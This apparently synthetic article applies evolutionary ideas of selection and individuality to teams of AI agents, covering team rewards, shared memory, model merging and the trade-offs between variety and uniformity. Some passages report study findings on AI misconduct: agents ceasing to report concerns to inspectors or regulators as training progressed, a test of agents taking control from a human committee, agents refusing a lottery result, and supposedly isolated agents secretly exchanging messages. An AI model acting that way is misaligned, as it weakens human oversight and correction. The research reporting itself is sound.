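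In his 2026 paper, Rainey described current large language models as showing "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them without the models reproducing independently. This description fits a model that one company keeps updating better than it fits the branching families of published models, which have recorded descendants. Language models could still act as a scaffold by changing which people succeed. Rainey thought the combination of humans and AI would need its own reproduction and heredity to become an individual. He thought this could happen if AI lineages began to replicate and joined with humans, or if people passed AI on to their children.

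He also suggested that businesses may already provide conditions that favour such a change. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily produce offspring that resemble them. If a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. This would be a team template with people in some of the roles. Franchise chains already do something similar with manuals and training, but AI might copy more of what a business does, and do so more accurately.

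Whole societies are less promising candidates. Rainey argued in 2023 that societies don't leave offspring societies. When one society expands and replaces another, he wrote, it is much like grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain. Bownds (2025), in a blog post recommending Rainey and Hochberg's article, took it to suggest that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of culture and AI, but adding AI to a society does not by itself give it offspring.

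If selection came to act on businesses or families together with their AI, people might not be in charge. Rainey compared their possible position to that of mitochondria, whose free-living ancestors became an essential but subordinate part of the cell. Such a business might keep the employees who complied best with its AI system. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, the 2026 paper was meant to clarify how such a transition could be recognized.

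The removal test applies to these partnerships too. If the law on personal devices lapsed, people would still have children, but a device's contents would pass on only where parents chose to copy them. Rainey expected growing dependence to make the outside rule unnecessary. Researchers could check this by seeing whether, without the law, children still received their own parents' settings more often than other people's, and whether families with more useful settings still had more children.

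## Practices that limit competition within a team of AI agents

Competition within a team is well controlled only if people copy the team's template whole. If they instead keep the best member of each team and discard the others, the members compete with one another, and it matters whether anything restrains them.

### When team members compete

Team members compete in the evolutionary sense only when a person or program keeps, copies or gives more work to some of them because of their individual scores. Agents that argue throughout a task are not competing in this sense if the next team starts from the same settings regardless of which agent wins.

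Some systems do select among agents. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid in auctions for the right to handle parts of a task. An agent earns any immediate reward plus a payment from the agent that acts after it. Agents that keep bidding more than the work is worth go bankrupt, and the system replaces them. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve a model's instructions by producing many versions, testing them and making new versions from the best. If a firm used such a tool on each role separately and judged each version by its own results, the versions would compete for a place in the team.

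Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had different instructions. Agents earned money for every answer. One market fined them for mistakes, and another charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

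Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how they were paid, so selection changed them without any of them trying to compete. A firm that managed a team of agents this way would also be selecting among them, although the agents in these markets were not a team.

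### Starting every member from one template

A firm can prevent much of this competition by starting all its members from the same template, much as an animal limits competition among its cells by developing from a single cell. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work in teams of this kind. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. All the copies have the same weights, so replacing one member's weights with another's would change nothing. The copies differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen during the task.

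In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested whether selecting individuals has the same effect as selecting teams when a team's members are identical. They simulated 100 teams of ten small robots for 300 generations. Some teams consisted of clones and others of robots with different control rules. The researchers bred from either the best individuals or the best teams.

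In the hardest task, a robot earned a point for itself by moving a small object to the target area. Moving a large object took two robots and earned a point for every member of the team, so robots that ignored large objects always scored more than their cooperative team-mates. Mixed teams bred from the best individuals collected mostly small objects, while mixed teams bred from the best teams and both kinds of clone team collected mostly large ones. Among clones, it made no significant difference whether the researchers selected individuals or teams, because a successful robot and its team-mates carried the same rules.

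The cloned teams also scored higher than both kinds of mixed team. The lack of competition may be just part of the reason, because a clone has to coordinate with only one kind of partner, whereas a robot in a mixed team has to work with nine different ones. But mixed teams bred from the best individuals did better than clones at a task that needed no cooperation, apparently because they tried ten times as many sets of rules.

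### Whether identical copies stay alike

A shared set of weights can keep agents more alike than a bottleneck keeps cells, because computers can copy a file exactly while dividing cells accumulate mutations. But an agent's memory can change within minutes. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes an experiment with ten agents on a simulated grid. All ten used the same language model and began without personalities or memories. They could move, message nearby agents and keep a summary of what had happened, and they developed different personalities through these interactions.

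Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, measured how much an agent's behaviour depends on its memory. Their 50 agents ran on the same model but began with different personas (written descriptions of a character). The researchers also created an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, and gave either its persona or its accumulated memory to 20 of the others. On personality tests, each kind of transplant moved the recipients about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent, and memory had a slightly larger effect. When two agents exchanged memories and conversation histories in the running simulation, each began to act like the other from its next turn.

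All 20 recipients had the same donor, whose extreme character may have been unusually easy to transfer. Even so, the result suggests that if a firm copied its best-scoring agent's memory to the others, it would be selecting among the members of a uniform team.

### Discarding what members learn

A firm can delete members' memories after each job and change only a template that it keeps in reserve. Members may still diverge while they work, but their successors do not inherit the differences, just as germ-soma separation keeps changes in an animal's body cells from passing to its offspring.

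Kimi K2.5, a model trained to direct other agents, comes close to this arrangement. According to Zarov and colleagues, its developers froze the weights of the subordinate agents and trained only the agent that directed them. They did this because it was hard to tell which agent deserved credit for a result, and because training all the agents together was unstable.

The directing agent is only partly like a germ line, because it does some of the team's work and learns from it, whereas an animal's germ cells do not learn from what its muscles do. Developers can also undo the separation. If a firm deletes its agents' memories but retrains the template on transcripts from the five agents with the best individual ratings, the next generation inherits what those five did differently. The firm has then selected among members, even though it copied none of them directly.

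### Rewarding the team

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Zarov and colleagues rewarded the agents as a team. They ran the same task 16 times, added up all the agents' rewards in each run, and compared the totals. When a run scored above average, the training made everything its agents had written more likely. Apart from small penalties for faulty tool use, the training did not distinguish between better and worse agents in the same run.

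Whether the developer rewards individual scores or the team's total matters even when all members share the same weights. Suppose two copies of a model would normally score 10 each, but one takes 3 points' worth of computing time from the other, and they score 13 and 7. If the developer rewards each copy for its own score, training strengthens the behaviour of the copy that took the time, and both copies become more likely to do the same because they share weights. If the developer rewards the total, which is still 20, taking the time brings no advantage, and if it wastes any time, training discourages it. Waibel's robots did not have this problem because selection copied a robot's whole set of rules, including the rules its victims were following, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a single action.

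Over 200 steps of training, the teams in *Avalon-M1* raised their average score on 16 tests from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a team-mate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Only a comparison with similar teams trained on individual rewards could show how much of this the collective reward caused. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained on a team reward alone did as well as agents trained with methods for dividing credit among team members.

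A collective reward can also encourage free-riding, because a member that contributed nothing still benefits when the team does well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that one method with a shared reward does not directly address this. Developers have tried several compromises:

- *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a reward for each role to the team's reward. In a team that writes and tests software, the team's reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes.
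- *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) scores the useful parts of each message separately, although one model plays every member.
- Another method in the survey estimates how much each agent adds to every possible combination of team-mates. This soon becomes impractical, since eight agents have 256 combinations and 20 have over a million.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) treats the choice as a matter of degree, and defines how much of its own reward an agent can keep before cooperation fails. In a simple public goods game, each of *n* agents decides how much to put into a common pot, which the game multiplies by *k* and divides equally. An agent that contributes one token gets back only *k*/*n*, which is less than 1 when *k* is smaller than *n*. Now suppose each agent keeps a share *s* of its earnings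 and divides the rest equally among the others. Contributing then pays if

*s* < *k*/*n*

If *k* is 2, agents in a team of four can each keep nearly half of their own earnings and still have reason to contribute, but agents in a team of 64 can keep only about 3%. A small individual bonus that is harmless in a small team may therefore undermine cooperation in a large one.

Rewarding agents as a team resembles Muir's selection of hens by the cage more than it resembles any mechanism inside an animal. But Muir bred from successful families, while training on team rewards updates one model using the results of all the teams, so no particular team leaves descendants.

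### Drawing lots

If some roles bring higher scores than others, a team can assign roles at random, which resembles fair meiosis. Suppose the leader of a four-agent team always scores 12 and the others 8. With fixed roles, a firm that copies the best scorer will always copy the leader. With random roles, every member averages 9 over many tasks, so no member has a lasting advantage.

Meiosis prevents competition between the two versions of a gene because chance decides which one gets copied, whatever their qualities. Assigning roles to agents at random does not work the same way if the firm still copies the agent with the best score. Random roles remove the differences in score that come from the job, so the remaining differences depend more on the agents' own traits. This can make selection among the agents more effective.

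Pilgrim and colleagues ran a lottery of this kind for comparison. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with copies of other randomly chosen agents, after a model had rewritten the copies' instructions. Average accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but when the model rewrote instructions, it may have tended to make them more elaborate. A lottery can therefore remove selection among members without preventing them from changing in a consistent direction.

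Unlike chromosomes, agents may also refuse the result of a draw. Zarov and colleagues tested their model as the eight-agent crew of a shelter that was running out of breathable gas. Two agents had to leave for the other six to survive. The crew could draw lots to choose them, but the result was not binding. The chosen agents complied 61% of the time early in training and 68% at the end. In 2 of the last 30 runs, most of the chosen agents refused, nobody else volunteered and the gas ran out. Because the lottery decided who left rather than who was copied, the test measured compliance with a draw but not the draw's effect on selection.

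### Penalizing and reporting team-mates

AI agents on a team might limit competition by penalizing or reporting one another, much as worker honeybees do by eating eggs laid by other workers. However, experiments have given conflicting results on whether penalties make language models more cooperative.

Zarov and colleagues had their model play a public goods game at several stages of its training. Without punishment, average contributions rose from 49% of what the agents had to 81%, then fell to 31% and recovered to about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested other models and reports that punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025)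 also tested games with punishments and rewards, and mainly claims that models trained to reason at length become free-riders. The effect of punishment may therefore depend on the model and the game's details, so a developer could not assume that it would work in a new team.

Even where punishment works in these games, it differs from egg-eating because the punished agents lose tokens, not descendants. It would become policing in Clarke's sense if a firm used token counts to choose which agents to copy, or if a team-mate's report could stop an agent from being copied. The incentives differ too, because destroying another worker's egg can help spread a worker bee's genes, whereas an agent gains nothing from reporting a team-mate unless its training or instructions make reporting worthwhile.

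Rewarding the team as a whole may reduce rivalry among its members, but it might also discourage them from reporting problems to people outside it. In a simulation where agents could take control away from a human committee, the agents trained by Zarov and colleagues never did so in 300 runs. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from the hundredth step onwards agents reported concerns in at most 7% of runs. In another test, at least 99% of agents refused to sign a falsified safety report at every stage of training. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then rose to 53% by the end. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

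### Cooperation by instruction and by removing selection

A model may cooperate because of its training or instructions, even if selection would favour selfish versions of it. Most experiments on cooperation among language models test only whether models cooperate given their training and instructions, because the agents that do best are not copied.

GovSim, an early example introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), gives agents a shared resource that runs out if they take too much. Most models failed to preserve it, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was important to success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes groups of five agents that all used the same model. Sharing the same weights was evidently not enough to make agents cooperate. The paper also describes an instruction that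 warned agents what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable amount. This instruction is meant to change how agents act, but it would not stop a greedier version from spreading if a firm later copied the agents that harvested most. Agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) can punish one another and vote on rules, but they adapt during the game and pass no settings to successors.

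*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment that included selection. Agents played a game in which one player can give up resources to help another. After each of ten generations, the half with the most resources survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those running on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those running on Gemini 1.5. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the design cannot show whether selection caused these changes or whether the models tended to alter the advice in a particular direction.

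In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated selection more directly. They told three models to write strategies for three games with either a collective or a selfish attitude. Each of 512 simulated users then tended to copy the model and attitude of users whose agents earned more. The table shows the results for small and large groups after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst total the group could earn, to 100%, the best.

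| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

When agents copied others based on individual success, selfishness was favoured in large groups. Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups helped cooperators in small groups. When groups form at random, a quarter of the variance lies between groups of four, but only a sixty-fourth between groups of 64. However, agents also lost more by contributing in large groups. In the public goods game, an agent that contributed one token got back half a token in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difference came from selection between groups.

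Selection by individual success does not always eliminate cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined strategies that language models had written for a repeated two-player game, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions. An agent with only one partner can respond directly to that partner's selfishness by no longer cooperating, which is much harder in a group of 64.

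To find out what removing selection contributes, researchers would need to keep the model, instructions and task the same and change only the rule for copying. They could copy the best members, the best teams, or members chosen at random. Waibel and colleagues compared the first two rules in robots, and Pilgrim and colleagues compared the first and third in agents that did not work together. If teams of language-model agents stayed cooperative under all three rules, their training or instructions would be enough to explain the cooperation. If cooperation declined only when researchers copied the best individual members, a firm that relied on cooperative instructions would also have to watch which agents it copied.

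## Practices that create or erase differences between teams of AI agents

Selection can act between teams when a firm copies its best teams whole, but only if the teams differ, the differences affect which teams the firm copies, and the copies inherit those differences. Ordinary business decisions affect all three conditions. If a firm gives every team the same instructions to save effort, selection has little to act on, even if the firm ranks the teams every week.

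### Differences that successors inherit

Two teams can produce different work even though their successors would inherit the same settings. Copying the better team then changes nothing, as with the identical swarms.

Teams can also inherit different settings yet produce the same work. Suppose one team's template requires agents to ask a person before spending more than $1,000, and another's does not. The two teams behave alike until someone asks them to make a large purchase. Until then, selection cannot act on the difference, but teams created from each template still inherit its version of the rule.

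| Source of a difference between teams | Whether a successor inherits it |
|---|---|
| Chance in what the model writes | No |
| Easier or harder tasks | No, unless the team's records of them pass to its successor |
| Habits that agents develop while working together | Only if the successor receives their memories or learns from them |
| Instructions, tools and roles | Yes, if the firm copies the template |
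| Fine-tuned weights | Yes, until the firm changes the model |

### How similar models' answers are

A firm might try to make its teams differ by using models from several developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such models differ in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

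Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

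Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of errors and two others attract 15% each, two unrelated models will agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Whatever the cause, shared errors are a problem for a firm that uses one model to catch another's mistakes.

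Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 requests that have no single right answer and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

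Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar by this measure. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity remains unexplained. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of responses still compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Neither team collected human answers for comparison.

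Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. This matters for selection because successors can inherit instructions. Teams whose models give similar answers by default may still behave differently if their templates differ.

### One model for every team

Giving every team the same base model removes differences in weights, but teams can still differ in everything else, and those differences can be large. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of programming tasks the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of changes to the agents' code, with the underlying model's weights unchanged. Descendants could inherit all of that improvement because it was in the code.

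When a provider updates a model that every team uses, all the teams change at once. The update replaces any differences in how the old model worked, but its effect on differences in code or instructions is harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues ran their original agent and their best one on two other models:

| Underlying model | Original agent | Best evolved agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
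| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |

Changing the model reduced the difference between the agents in one case and increased it in the other. A provider-wide update can therefore make old differences matter less, more or in a new way. It erases them only if the new model makes them irrelevant, for example by doing without being prompted what one team's special instructions used to achieve.

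### Common libraries and shared memory

Firms can also make teams more alike by giving them a shared library of instructions. If every team loads the library's current version before each job, an edit reaches all of them, and no team can pass on its own version of that text. Teams can still differ in whatever the library does not cover.

Shared memory also reduces differences in what teams know. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a repository in which agents store material from their work for other agents to retrieve. One team's discovery can then help every team, so the team that made it gains little lasting advantage.

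Sharing experience can be useful even though it weakens selection between teams. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a system that lets agents reuse the experience of agents serving other people. This helped most when an agent had no relevant experience of its own, but larger pools of memory did not necessarily help more. Agents still had to apply general guidance to the needs of the person they served. A firm that followed this design would keep some differences between its agents' memories, but these would reflect differences between users and need not make one agent more likely to be copied than another.

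### How fast mixing removes differences

Sharing is often only partial, and a short calculation shows how much difference survives it. Suppose that in each cycle every team replaces a fraction *m* of its inherited settings with the average of all the teams. If a team's setting is *x* and the average is x̄, its new setting is

(1 − *m*)*x* + *m*x̄

Each cycle multiplies every team's distance from the average by (1 − *m*). Variance is the average of the squared distances, so each cycle multiplies it by (1 − *m*)². If *m* is 0.2, 64% of the variance remains after one cycle and about 11% after five (0.64⁵).

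Teams also acquire new differences, for example when people edit their instructions. If each cycle adds new variance *v*, unrelated to the existing differences, the variance *V* between teams settles where the gains balance the losses:

*V* = (1 − *m*)²*V* + *v*, so *V* = *v*/(1 − (1 − *m*)²)

With *m* at 0.2, it settles at *v*/0.36, or about 2.8*v*.

| Fraction replaced each cycle (*m*) | Variance left after five cycles if nothing new appears | Variance at which the teams settle if each cycle adds *v* |
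|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 10.3*v* |
| 0.2 | 11% | 2.8*v* |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3*v* |
| 1 | 0% | *v* |

Even a small amount of regular mixing therefore prevents old differences from building up. When *m* is 1, the teams still differ by *v*, but all the differences are new, and the next cycle averages them away.

However, mixing does not destroy improvements. Suppose one team in ten finds an improvement worth 10 points and the others find none, so the average gain is 1 point. After five cycles with *m* at 0.2, the successful team's lead has shrunk to 3.3 points, but the average gain is still 1. If the firm had replaced all the other teams with copies of the successful one, the average gain would have risen to 10.

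The calculation fits settings that can take intermediate values. Written instructions do not usually blend, since a team either adopts another team's checklist or does not. If every team adopts the best checklist, they all get its full benefit at once, and that difference between them disappears. If teams exchange instructions at random, the differences can last much longer, but the exchanges break up successful combinations. Individual instructions may then be better candidates for units of selection than teams.

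### Averaging models

Developers can average the weights of several fine-tuned models to make a new one. If a firm did this with all its teams' models and gave the result to every team, *m* would be 1 for the weights.

Merging works better when the models differ. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) describes a test with starting populations of ten models, ranging from ten copies of one model to ten different models. Performance rose with the number of different models, and ten different models performed 13.58% better on average than ten copies. Part of this result is unsurprising, because averaging identical models gives the same model.

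Combining models reduces the differences that make combining them useful. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), an ordinary method of combining models soon made the population too uniform to improve much further. A method that made the models compete kept more variety and reached better results. With weaker competition, the population settled earlier on worse solutions.

### Separate training, tools and roles

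Models that start with the same weights can diverge if they are trained separately. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and Tenenbaum (2025) trained several copies of one base model on independent sets of data, which the models had produced by interacting with one another. The copies specialized, and the group kept improving for many more rounds than a single model trained on its own output. If a firm trained a separate model for each team in this way, a new team could inherit its parent team's specialization through the weights. The experiment used reasoning tasks, so it does not show how far other traits, such as honesty, would diverge.

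Giving agents different tools and roles creates differences between teams only if the teams have different sets. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared teams of 2 to 16 agents that were uniform or that varied in persona, model, or both. With the same number of model calls, varied teams consistently did better than larger uniform ones. But if a firm responded by giving every team the same mixture of models and personas, the teams would be identical even though the agents within each one differed.

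Assembling teams from a common pool can have much the same effect. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) describes a system that picks agents for each task from a pool, avoids grouping agents with overlapping skills, and records how well agents perform and which pairs work well together. The agents and these records outlast the teams. By the founding rule, teams drawn at random from one pool are more alike the larger they are, and giving every team a full set of skills would make them more alike still.

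### Separate memory and local conventions

Teams with the same weights and instructions can develop different habits. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, simulated populations of 24 agents that all ran on one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see the results of only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

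With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. Populations of up to 200 agents did so too. Different runs with the same model could settle on different letters, so a convention can distinguish one group from another even if nobody gave the groups different settings. If a firm copied a group's memories along with its instructions, the new group would start with the old group's convention.

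A new group might not keep the letter it inherits, however. Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them. When Ashery and colleagues started populations running on Llama 3.1 with the less favoured of two letters, they switched to the other without any outside pressure. The model's tendencies would then erase a difference that had passed correctly from one group to the next.

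Newcomers can also erase a convention. The researchers added agents that always used the rival letter, and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. The number needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Moving a few agents between teams might therefore be enough to make the teams alike, although ordinary agents moved this way would probably be easier to win over than the ones in the experiment, which never changed their choice.

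Separate memories keep teams different only if the separation works. In August 2026, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the finding.

Keeping memory private can also prevent agents from coordinating when they depend on one another. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports tests on pairs of agents with interdependent tasks. With one version of the instructions, pairs running on GPT-6 Astra succeeded together in 49 of 50 trials when they shared a store of notes, and in none when each agent had a private store. In a second implementation, the counts were 47 and none. Pairs running on Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded even with a shared store, mainly because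 most agents wrote nothing in it. A firm that wants agents to coordinate well within teams, and the teams to stay different, would therefore share memory within each team but not between teams.

### Copying whole teams with small changes

Some recent systems copy and alter whole teams. In *EvoMAS* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe each team in a file that lists its agents' models, instructions and tools, and which agents pass work to which. For each task, the system chooses several of these files and makes new ones, either by changing one kind of component in a single file or by taking the pattern of communication from one file and combining the agents' settings from two. A language model scores the resulting teams, with a penalty for cost, and the best one joins the pool for later tasks.

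This is close to the copied team template, and it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The small changes preserve most of a successful team, whereas combining two teams can separate agents that worked well together. On a test of reasoning, the system scored 58.7%, and a method that evolves individual agents scored 48.2%. But 5.9 points of the 10.5-point difference came from letting the system choose different models for different roles, so the comparison does not show how much treating the team as the unit of selection helped.

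In other systems, it is less clear that selection acts on teams. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents as the fundamental unit of evolution. In each round, however, the system ranks agents individually by performance and novelty, and makes the top two into a parent group. These two share records of what they have tried, and each produces one altered offspring. The next round may pair different agents, so individual agents have lines of descent but groups do not.

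The results are better evidence for sharing than for selection between groups. After producing 60 agents, the sharing system solved 71.0% of a set of programming tasks, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced as many agents but kept its branches separate solved 56.7%. The sharing system's best agent combined discoveries from 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for the other system's best agent. Separate branches preserved variety, but useful tools that appeared in one branch never reached the others.

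*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has only one team at a time. A supervising agent watches the team write software, works out why it has stopped making progress, and redesigns it. On one task, the supervisor went through more than 100 designs. Each version inherits a store of files from earlier ones but has no rival teams to compete with, so the process is closer to repeated engineering than to selection.

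Copying a team's files does not guarantee that its successor inherits what the files contain. The fourth version of one team recommended a promising technique, but only in its own report. The next three versions ignored the technique, although the report was in the shared files. The supervisor then added an agent to collect earlier findings in a single document, and required all later teams to read it. The technique passed its first test in the next version.

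### Which teams to keep

Scoring whole teams is not enough if the firm then copies only their best members, as the example of two teams of four agents showed. If the firm replaces whole teams, it also has to decide how many weaker ones to keep. Replacing every team with copies of the current winner removes all inherited differences between teams at once, and selection between them cannot resume until new differences arise.

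Zhang and colleagues avoided this by keeping every agent that could still edit code. Agents with high scores or few offspring were more likely to become parents, but all of them had some chance. This worked better than always altering the latest version. The line that led to the best agent included two drops in performance, so copying only the current best would have cut it off.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system, tries to judge an agent's prospects more directly. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it measures how productive an agent's whole clade is, meaning the agent and its descendants. A firm could do the same with teams, and keep a mediocre team whose altered copies tended to do well.

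### The case for variety

The more teams differ in quality, the more a firm gains by picking the best one. If the quality of ten teams follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best team will be about 7.7 points above average. If mixing has reduced the variance to 11% of its original value, the best will be only about 2.5 points above average. These figures assume that the firm can measure quality accurately. In practice, the smaller the real differences are, the more likely the apparent winner was just lucky.

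Varied teams are also less likely to make the same mistake together. If the errors of any two teams have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* teams' estimates is as reliable as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. Ten teams are therefore worth only 1.2 independent ones if *r* is 0.8, and 2.2 if *r* is 0.4. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups of agents from different model families gave less correlated answers than uniform groups on three sets of difficult questions.

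Shared mistakes can harm outsiders too. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank applicants for similar jobs, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. With 20 firms, if the rankings were random and independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom independent human recruiters would also have rejected, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap between 0.3% and 20%.

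### The case for uniformity

Uniform teams are easier to test. Suppose a firm can run 1,000 tests and is looking for a fault that appears once in 500 tasks. If all its teams are identical, it has about an 86% chance of seeing the fault. If it has ten different teams and runs 100 tests on each, its chance of seeing such a fault in any particular team is only about 18%. But a fault the firm misses in a uniform system will be present in every team.

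Variety among teams can make it less likely that all of them fail together, but more likely that at least one fails. Suppose each of ten teams has a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given task. If the teams are identical and always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is almost zero, but the chance that at least one does is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Variety is therefore safer when one working team is enough to prevent harm, as when teams check the same design, while uniformity is safer when one failure is enough to cause harm, as when any team could leak the same secret.

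Uniformity also leaves teams less scope to evolve in directions nobody wants. Zhang and colleagues warned that if tests do not capture everything people want from an agent, repeated self-improvement could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which worked in isolated environments. Reducing differences between teams would slow any such amplification, but it would also slow selection for good behaviour. It would not stop changes that affect every team at once, such as a faulty update to the base model.

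A firm can have variety without much selection between teams if a team's performance doesn't affect how many copies of it the firm makes. For example, the firm could keep three teams with different models and instructions, give each a third of the work whatever its score, and restart each from its own reviewed template. The teams could still catch one another's mistakes, but a team that scored well would gain no extra copies. The firm would give up any improvements that selection between teams might bring, and it would have to test three templates instead of one.
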